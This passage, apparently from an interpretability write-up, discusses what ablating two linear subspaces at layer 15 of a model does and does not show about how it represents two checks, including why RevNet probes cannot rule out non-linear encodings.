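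The researchers can say that two linear subspaces at layer 15 behave like the two checks. They can also say that the model relies on these subspaces, because removing the 16 dimensions lowered its accuracy from 97%. If accuracy had not changed, they would have had to consider a parasite feature or a second copy of the checks elsewhere in the model. They cannot rule out that the model also encodes the midpoint non-linearly, because the RevNets that could find such an encoding can fit almost anything.
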